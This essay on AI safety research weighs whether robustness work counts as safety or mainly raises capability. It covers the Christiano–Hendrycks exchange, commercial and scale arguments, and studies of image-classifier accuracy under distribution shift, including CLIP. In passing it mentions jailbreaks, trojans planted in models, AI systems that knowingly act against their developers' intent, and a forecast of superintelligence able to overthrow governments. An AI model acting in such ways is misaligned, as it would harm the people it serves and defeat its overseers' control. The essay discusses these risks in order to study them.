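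The other weakness of this view is that commercial pressure may work too late. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers say that few people were losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities in 2023, and they expect the incentive to fix them to grow as companies deploy profitable but vulnerable systems. They gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it never would be. By transformative AI they mean systems on which a large part of the world economy would depend, and by "solved" they mean only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses, but they give the highest probability to commercial pressure working too late.

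Delays in improving robustness matter most when one AI model scores another during training, because a defence that arrives two years late will not undo what the scored model has already learned. In an ordinary product, the same delay may mean only two more years of avoidable errors. The value of early research therefore depends heavily on what happens before companies would have developed the same defences themselves.

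A commercial incentive to adopt a method also doesn't show that companies would have invented it. Delaney and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. Companies now have a strong reason to use it because it makes models more helpful, but they might not have developed it as early on their own.

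The sceptics' point about priorities still holds. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of interactions between AI systems and only one on deliberately building small examples of misaligned models. They did not expect company incentives in these areas to improve much. In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, Hendrycks and his co-author likewise described adversarial robustness as well known in machine learning, and areas such as moral decision-making as extremely neglected. A researcher who could work equally well on any of these topics has good reason to choose one that companies are likely to ignore.

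### The argument from scale

The scale argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his view, researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation work on improvements that later systems make obsolete.

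In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues consider benchmarks that capture a real safety property and whose scores closely follow general capability. They expect more capable models to improve on these benchmarks even if current models struggle, so they suggest that safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist as models grow. This argument requires only that companies keep building more capable models for any reason, whereas the commercial argument requires customers to want robustness.

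This view does require robustness to improve enough, and soon enough. A score that rises with capability may still be too low when companies start using a model in hospitals or cars. The view also requires the benchmark to measure the property that matters, a condition Ren and colleagues state themselves. A model could steadily improve on a fixed set of strange photographs and still be easy to fool with images designed for that purpose.

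Scale may also help only after someone has found the right method. In the 2019 pretraining experiments by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, protection against attack depended on training with images altered to fool the model, so more data helped once researchers knew how to use it. If every developer adopted such a method, robustness might start to rise with scale, and a later observer could easily conclude that robustness research had been unnecessary.

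In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues recommend judging a new technique partly by how much it makes a safety score improve with scale, so that later models improve without further safety work. If a widely adopted technique did this for adversarial robustness, they would move research effort elsewhere. Their argument therefore supports early research on such techniques, and gives a reason to stop once that research has succeeded.

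The argument is weaker as a judgement on the years from 2016 to 2022 than as advice about what to do next. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks may have measured something distinct in earlier models and only later come to track general capability. They also found that similar verbal arguments had supported both benchmarks that track capability and benchmarks that don't. Without building tests and trying them on successive models, researchers in 2019 could hardly have known which problems scale would solve.

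### What each argument covers

The two arguments apply to different kinds of robustness. In the table below, the judgements about commercial demand are rough, and the scale column is based on the models that Ren and colleagues tested.

| Kind of robustness | Commercial argument | Scale argument |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Strong, since cameras meet fog, blur and compression in ordinary use | Plausible, but outside their tests |
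| Hard photographs | Strong for products that accept varied pictures | Strong, since ImageNet-A scores closely follow ImageNet accuracy |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Strong where a product needs a safe fallback, as in a driverless car | Open, since they did not test it |
| Small deliberate changes to pixels | Weak, since defences reduce accuracy and companies often have cheaper options | Weak, since accuracy under PGD attack does not rise with ordinary accuracy |
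| Jailbreaks | Strong for common attacks, weaker for expert ones | Weak, since resistance does not rise with capability |

The sceptical case is strongest for hard photographs, where customers want better performance and more capable models already provide it, and weakest for small deliberate changes to pixels. Companies have a clear reason to work on jailbreaks but cannot expect a larger model to solve the problem for them. For corrupted images and unfamiliar inputs, the scale argument depends on how closely robustness follows ordinary accuracy.

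## The view that robustness gains count as safety even when they raise capability

In early 2023 Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should not avoid useful work just because it also improves capabilities. His two main examples were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he had worked on at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Hendrycks replied in the same online discussion and defended a strict rule against raising general capability.

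### Altman's stronger claim

Christiano was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had gone further in an interview that January. In the part reproduced in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing". He expected deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to solve the problems of both, and said that progress on capabilities had let OpenAI make its systems safer. He still said he wanted to see much more safety research.

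Christiano agreed that faster progress reduces harm from errors, since a smarter system is less likely to crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown or start a war by misreading a strategic situation. But he thought such errors were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. He worried most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and for those he thought what mattered was how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability.

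Suppose AI systems become able to do catastrophic damage at some level of capability, and that a system at that level has a 5% chance of trying. Reaching that level in 2030 instead of 2035 leaves the 5% unchanged and gives researchers five fewer years to reduce it. Weaker systems could not have done the damage, so replacing them sooner doesn't make it less likely. Christiano could imagine a period in which systems are already dangerous and become less so as they get smarter, for example because they can defend against other AI systems. He thought this was obviously not the situation in 2023.

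Christiano's standard is close to the 2022 proposal to compare models of equal capability. He and Hendrycks agree that, for deliberate harm, a model that is safer only because it is smarter is not real progress. But the scores for corrupted images and hard photographs mostly count errors, and Christiano accepts that smarter systems are safer in that respect.

### Commercial value and general capability

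Christiano pointed out that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of machine learning. Any work that makes practical systems more robust will therefore make products more valuable, and he thought the same was true of work that stops models from confidently stating falsehoods. He expected much safety progress to come from solving problems people already have, and a rule against work that makes products more valuable would exclude most of that progress.

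Hendrycks agreed that robust products are worth more but denied that this makes them more capable. He used "general capabilities" to mean abilities such as prediction, classification, reasoning and planning, which help with a very wide range of tasks. For images, his main measure was ImageNet accuracy, because it correlates extremely well with performance on many other tasks. Improving adversarial robustness lowers ImageNet accuracy, so he did not think it raised general capabilities as a side effect.

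He conceded that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, which could bring existential risks closer. He considered this effect very small compared with direct work on capabilities. He also thought this objection would rule out too much, since even discussing existential risk draws attention to AI and might attract investment.

This reply answers much of Christiano's point about products. Suppose a new method helps a delivery robot's camera cope with fog without changing its accuracy in clear weather. The robot becomes easier to sell, but Hendrycks would record a safety gain with no capabilities externality, and Christiano would welcome it too. Someone like Critch, who worries that robustness hastens deployment, would have a reason to object. Christiano himself complained that people use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, a definition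 he called fuzzy.

Hendrycks and Christiano still disagree about methods that raise both robustness and accuracy, as some kinds of pretraining do. Hendrycks said that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else. Under Christiano's approach, safety researchers would have a reason to leave if the newcomers would do the same work anyway, but not just because accuracy had started to rise.

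### Putting a price on acceleration

Christiano proposed judging research by its safety progress minus a penalty for bringing powerful AI closer. In symbols, the value of a project is

$$V = S - X \cdot A$$

where $S$ is safety progress, $A$ is the acceleration of AI timelines and $X$ is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress.

He thought a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability is better than one that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, where a unit of either takes similar labour to discover. The safety-capabilities ratio, taken literally, would always favour the project with no capability gain. Under the formula, which project is better depends on $X$. If one unit of capability brings one unit of acceleration, the two projects compare as follows.

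| $X$ | Value of 1 safety, 0 capability | Value of 10 safety, 1 capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | −2 |

The projects are equally good when 1 = 10 − $X$, which gives $X$ = 9. Below 9, the project that raises capability is better. Between 9 and 10, it still does some good, but less than the other one. Above 10, it does net harm. Christiano gave no figure for $X$, though his verdict implies one below 9.

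The example also assumes that avoiding capability gains means giving up nine-tenths of the safety progress. If the project with no capability gain produced 6 units of safety instead of 1, it would be better whenever $X$ exceeded 4. If it produced 10, it would be better at any positive $X$. Hendrycks thinks there are plenty of such projects, including transparency, anomaly detection, most adversarial robustness research and work on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). Christiano thinks a researcher who avoids all capability gains would have to abandon realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

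Trading safety progress against acceleration at a fixed rate may also be too simple. In *A note about differential technological development*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares rejects the argument that two units of alignment progress justify one unit of capabilities progress. He imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are hired. If safety research is like this, a project can add a lot of parallel progress and still do harm by shortening the time left for the 25-year pieces. The numbers are invented, and a field that can do most of its work in parallel would lose much less from starting it slightly late.

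### How much does safety research speed up AI?

Capability gains from safety research matter little if they hardly accelerate AI. Christiano guessed that if 10% of researchers focused on safety and none of them worried about advancing capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and computing power matters so much. Safety researchers should add less, since they are not trying to speed anything up. If powerful AI were ten years away, a 1% faster pace would bring it about five weeks closer.

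He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. One participant in the discussion thought some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, and gave Christiano's own early work on human feedback as the best example. Hendrycks likewise cited InstructGPT, an OpenAI project in which an alignment team used human feedback to make language models follow instructions. He believed it had made ChatGPT arrive much earlier, which pushed Google to compete and drew many billions of dollars into the field.

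Christiano defended RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written the same January. A commenter estimated that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that RLHF improved only modestly on training models to imitate good answers. In his view, ChatGPT spread because OpenAI designed it for conversation, made it easy for anyone to use and released it when people still underestimated language models. He expected people to notice how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

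Altman's interview supports part of this account. He said OpenAI had offered developers the model for ChatGPT for about ten months before launching the chatbot, which suggests that the presentation mattered a great deal. But this doesn't show how little RLHF mattered, because that model may already have benefited from human feedback.

Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI, which included early language model training as well as RLHF, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. That might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He had a reason to prefer a low figure, but he also guessed that the work put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most. Robustness benchmarks for image classifiers played no comparable part in a famous product, so they probably affected timelines even less.

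He also doubted that slowing AI in this way would help much. If researchers avoid making models useful, he argued, people will underestimate them for longer, and companies may then catch up abruptly when they realise their mistake. He put less value on time gained earlier because he expected most of the effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous. He compared the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular.

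### A strict rule or a case-by-case judgement

Hendrycks accepted that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capability, but he still thought researchers should aim for minimal capabilities externalities. He drew on a distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and a decision procedure (how people choose what to do). For example, someone may believe that only consequences matter and still follow a rule against lying, because people who judge each lie on its merits tend to excuse too many.

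His reasons were uncertainty, the large incentives to build superhuman models, motivated reasoning and competitive pressure. He also repeated that a large field needs such a rule, and thought that without one, some alignment teams were substantially hastening powerful AI.

Under Christiano's formula, uncertainty about $X$ alone does not justify the strict rule. Suppose $X$ is either 2 or 12. Following the rule means choosing the project with no capability gain, which loses 7 units of value if $X$ is 2 and saves 3 if it is 12. The rule has the higher expected value only if the chance that $X$ is 12 exceeds 70%. This is the same as requiring the average $X$ to exceed 9, so a researcher who doesn't know $X$ can use its average.

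Bias favours the rule, because researchers who want to publish or ship a method may persuade themselves that $X$ is low. Risk aversion would also favour it, and Hendrycks allowed that he might just be particularly risk-averse. Christiano objected that the question should be quantitative and that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation supporting so much emphasis on externalities. The rule seemed to him like an appeal to duty in a case where most of the good arguments for such rules don't apply.

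Hendrycks's argument about bias is reasonable, but it supports measuring capability gains more directly than it supports forbidding them. A researcher who must report the change in ImageNet accuracy has less room for wishful thinking, whatever rule is used to judge whether the gain was worthwhile. But researchers cannot get $X$ from measurement alone, so wishful thinking could still affect it.

### Statements since 2023

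The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks leads, still commits on its *AI Safety Research* page to avoiding research that makes models safer by improving their general capabilities. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post accompanying *Safetywashing*, repeats that study's advice to work on problems that will persist as models grow, and warns that safety may get little computing power once AI automates AI research. If researchers found techniques of the kind sought in *Safetywashing*, which would make safety improve with scale, Altman's claim would become more accurate, and safety research would deserve some of the credit.

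Rohin Shah, who had disagreed with Critch about priorities, now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he favoured practical research that companies will use. This is close to Christiano's preference for solving existing problems, but it doesn't settle how to treat a capability gain that comes with the solution.

The case for caution has also become more urgent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time, so developers need to be able to hold capabilities back. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, opposes deliberately speeding up skills that would help AI systems do safety research. The post argues that faster progress leaves less time for every other project,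 including campaigns for a pause and technology for verifying how companies use computing power.

The same post challenges people who call their research very tractable but dismiss its side effects because they think the easy capability gains are gone. If the skills they are working on overlap with general capability, the two claims are hard to reconcile. This objection applies more strongly to deliberate work on reasoning than to robustness research whose capability gains are incidental. However, the post lists unreliability among the weaknesses that limit what AI systems can do in both safety research and AI research generally. A more robust AI agent could therefore speed up the development of its successors, which a more robust image classifier could hardly have done in 2019.

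Christiano himself has become more worried about acceleration. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes a meaningful risk that rapid progress will very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that in November Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

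These views imply a higher $X$ than in 2023. Christiano argued then that bringing ChatGPT's impact forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. Losing a week in 2026 does more harm. But his call for a pause is about deliberate work on capabilities, and even in 2023 he was more sympathetic to objections to scaling up models than to objections to incidental gains from safety research. He can therefore consistently support both a pause and robustness research.

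### What the disagreement turns on

How often the two positions disagree depends on how closely robustness scores follow capability. Christiano and Hendrycks can disagree only about methods that raise capability and also improve safety by more than the default trend. Methods that do both may be rare on some modern tests. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* newsletter reports that AI agents' vulnerability to attack is largely independent of model scale.

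They would also need to agree on what a correlation proves. If robustness and accuracy are closely correlated across many models, that might mean that greater capability improves robustness. It might also be because newer models benefit from both more computing power and more safety research, as a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out. In that case, the correlation would hide the contribution of safety research, which Christiano wants to count.

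The safety value of a robustness gain also depends on which failures one wants to prevent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes, where a system does not know it will cause harm, from misuse by people and from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They list better capabilities among the main remedies for mistakes, but they leave mistakes outside the scope of their plan and expect severe harm from them to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. A car that misreads a foggy sign makes a mistake, while a jailbreak enables misuse. Someone concerned mainly with road deaths therefore has good reason to value a robustness gain that comes entirely from capability, while someone concerned mainly with deliberate attacks has much less reason to.

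Christiano's defence does not cover all robustness research either. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he tentatively supports adversarial training even though it makes products more useful, but says researchers should show that their work addresses important failures. He is most interested in cases where developers cannot train on examples from real use, or where they care about failures too rare to appear in the training data. If a system fails catastrophically on one input in a million, a random test of 50,000 inputs has about a 95% chance of containing no such failure, so the average score could rise without showing whether these failures had become less common.

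## Whether accuracy on shifted images follows ordinary accuracy

On photographs from new sources, most image classifiers score almost exactly what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) showed this by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers. Most of the methods designed to make classifiers robust made little difference.

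The study separates natural distribution shifts, in which the test images are unaltered, from synthetic ones, in which software has altered them. ImageNet-C and PGD attacks are synthetic. The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Another natural test, ObjectNet, shows objects from varied angles and against random backgrounds, and two more consist of video frames.

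Of the 204 models, 78 were standard models trained only on ImageNet, without any robustness method. Taori and colleagues plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on each new test, and fitted a straight line to the standard models for each test. The line's $r^2$, the share of the variation in one score that it accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two video sets. Every standard model still did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both.

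### Effective robustness

Suppose one model falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on new ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new pictures, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the ordinary test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy reach. A model on the line scores 0.

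The line fits best after a transformation of both accuracies. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages must fail somewhere, and percentages also understate progress near the top. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, stretches the scale near both ends, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% becomes 0.04. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

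$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and linear regression on the baseline models supplies $w$ and $b$.

For ImageNetV2, $w = 0.91$ and $b = -0.47$ roughly reproduce the published figures. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a Google classifier trained with 300 million extra images, was the most accurate model in the study, at 88.3% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.883 is 2.02, and 0.91 × 2.02 − 0.47 = 1.37, which expit converts to a predicted accuracy of 79.7%. The model scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. It lost 7.5 points under the shift, compared with the 8.6 expected of a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

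This measure is the same as the differential gain in the 2022 proposal, except that it uses a fitted curve instead of an assumed slope and measures capability by ImageNet accuracy. Robustness researchers had therefore worked out how to control for capability two years before Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed it as a general rule for safety research.

High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that a model can rise above the line by sometimes answering at random. If a classifier scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% on ImageNetV2, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to about 38.2% and 32.2%. The baseline ImageNetV2 accuracy for a model that scores 38.2% on ImageNet is about 28.7%, so the altered classifier has an effective robustness of 3.5 points, three times that of EfficientNet-L2.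 For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings to the model it modifies, which is −32 points in this example. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### Robustness methods on natural photographs

The study included 86 models that used robustness methods. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50. The second uses DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training pictures in varied ways. The third uses adversarial training.

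| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Average accuracy under PGD | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 33.7 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 | 0.5 |

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points while lowering ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. This is a large differential gain by the 2022 rule, and better general capability cannot explain it. Adversarial training also achieved its purpose, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 14 points. But neither method helped much on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attack.

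These methods had higher effective robustness on other natural tests. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than the model it came from. Adversarially trained models also stood out on a test of accuracy on the worst frame in a short video clip, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set. However, their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points worse on that test than ordinary ones.

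The robustness methods of those years therefore did more than raise capability. They improved performance on the problems they targeted and on some related ones, but these gains were a poor predictor of performance on ordinary photographs from a new source. Taori and colleagues considered corruptions and attacks worth studying in their own right and did not want their results to discourage that research.

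### Why models fall on a line

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and many more kinds of data. They used the probit, a transformation very similar to the logit. The fit was nearly perfect for several shifts:

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
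| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted images as modern neural networks did. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data only moved it along this line.

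Their explanation starts from a simplified world with two categories. Each picture is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around a centre $\mu$ for one category and $-\mu$ for the other, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy that satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. Now let the shift change the centre to $\alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

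$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. Although classifiers differ in how well they learned the task, none has learned anything about the shift. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the second term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

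Real images are far more complicated, and Miller and colleagues offer this only as a starting point for a theory, but it does suggest when models should deviate from the line. An attacker who knows the model can choose $\Delta$ to lower its accuracy, which fits the finding that high ordinary accuracy does not make a model robust to PGD. A model trained on data resembling the shift can score above the line because its weights are no longer independent of $\Delta$.

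### What CLIP changed

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short written description of each category. It can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement compares the model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet scored 64.3% and CLIP scored 70.1%. This put CLIP about 6 points above the line, while the best ImageNet model in the 2020 study was 1.1 points above it. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that zero-shot models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

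The team then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its internal representation of the images. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but did not improve average accuracy under the natural shifts. ImageNet accuracy, the usual measure of general capability for image models, can therefore rise without a wider improvement.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the training objective. Earlier experiments had already provided evidence against size, because models trained on random fractions of a dataset stay on the same line relating accuracy on shifted images to ordinary accuracy.

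To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The model trained with text stayed close to the usual ImageNet line. On a different collection of Flickr pictures, they matched the accuracy of CLIP-style training without a language model, by searching the captions for category names. They concluded that almost all of CLIP's robustness came from its more diverse pictures. Language helped indirectly, since web captions allowed training on such a varied collection without labelling it by hand.

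Shi and colleagues questioned whether this should count as extra robustness. ImageNet is an in-distribution test for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on other web pictures. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ordinary test was made from YFCC.

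Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

They applied it to CLIP models they had trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection. The models' average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. Across the models in this comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R with an $R^2$ of 0.216, while the two accuracies together predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.982. Some larger models trained by others kept part of their advantage, including 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the explanation is incomplete.

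The improvement is real for users of the classifier under either calculation. Shi and colleagues show that it is roughly what one should expect from a model that has also learned from other kinds of pictures. CLIP's creators thought that training on such varied data had avoided the brittleness of deep learning in many cases without solving it. Their model scored only 88% on handwritten digits, where a small ordinary classifier can exceed 99%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) supports their view, finding that CLIP models were generally no more robust than standard ones outside natural shifts.

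### Where the line bends or breaks

Plotting accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet gives a bent line because of how ImageNet-A's creators selected the pictures. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate models, Taori and colleagues found that each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The two scores still rank models in nearly the same order, so *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, could report a rank correlation of 97.9%.

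The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, in which models must detect tumour. Miller and colleagues trained models on some hospitals' images and tested them on another's, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Heavily distorting the training images reduced it considerably, so here a robustness method helped with a problem that ordinary accuracy did not reveal.

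Accuracy on some corrupted images also follows ordinary accuracy poorly. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images, as their theory predicts.

Accuracy on shifted images can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises, as Teney and colleagues reported in 2022. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way this can happen, which is when some training examples are noisy and the inputs contain many nuisance features (details irrelevant to the category). Shortcuts can have the same effect, because they tend to keep models from learning more complicated but reliable signals.

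### Can a test with a strong line reveal shortcuts?

A strong linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images may show that the shifted test penalizes shortcuts too little. Suppose two classifiers must tell cows from camels. One uses only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". The other uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time on any background.

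| Test pictures | Background fits the animal | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Mild shift | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Reversed shift | 10% | 10% | 85% |

Under the mild shift, the classifier with higher ordinary accuracy still scores higher, although it has learned nothing about animals. This failure shows only under the reversed shift, where the other classifier scores higher. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that, for this reason, a benchmark with a strong linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy may be misspecified as a test of whether models rely on misleading cues.

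An earlier paper, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), tested standard methods on coloured handwritten digits, where colour is a misleading clue to the correct label. The methods did well on groups of images in which colour was related to the label in the usual way, and badly on a group in which the relation was reversed. When the researchers added a second reversed group, the worst result moved much closer to the typical one. The same methods can seem fragile or fairly robust, depending on which groups the benchmark contains.

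*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for data from unfamiliar sources, using seven collections of datasets. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best of the special methods. The special methods may not work, or the misleading cues in those datasets may have remained useful in the test images, in which case a method that removed them could not have shown a benefit.

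ImageNetV2 can still be a good estimate of accuracy on similar photographs, even if this argument is right. If grass accompanies most cows wherever people use the classifier, relying on grass reduces average accuracy only slightly. This reliance matters when the correlation suddenly reverses, and a test without such a reversal can't measure how badly the model will then fail.

### Current vision-language models

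Many current systems combine image recognition with a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Changes to the input can still substantially affect these systems. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks that show this, including one that applies many visual distortions at different strengths. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested relatives of CLIP with corruptions suited to six areas of use and found large differences in robustness.

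Models on the line also lose accuracy on shifted images, so a loss alone does not show that a model is off the line. To check, researchers need an ordinary test that matches the model's training data, which developers often keep private. Shi and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply directly to models whose training data is private. They also warn that images unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier may be familiar to a model trained on much of the web. The evidence for a precise line therefore comes mainly from older classifiers with known training data, and it is risky to assume that the same line holds for the newest systems.

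### What the line means for the dispute

A model that only moves along the line still makes fewer mistakes for its users. In OpenAI's comparison, the ResNet-101 misclassified about 357 of every 1,000 ImageNetV2 images, and EfficientNet-L2 about 192. By the approximate baseline, 154 of the 165 avoided errors come from higher ImageNet accuracy and 11 from effective robustness. Only the 11 count as differential progress under Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule, while Christiano's argument that smarter systems make fewer harmful errors applies to all 165. Miller and colleagues accept both ways of measuring progress, but say that a method that helps only by raising ordinary accuracy should be judged against other methods for raising accuracy.

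Results on natural photographs support the sceptics' argument about scale. Companies that improved ordinary accuracy would have obtained most of the gain on shifted images without any robustness research. The largest gain beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts came from CLIP, a project to build a broadly useful vision model. Fang and colleagues note that no earlier algorithmic technique had achieved such gains on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, despite years of research on reliability.

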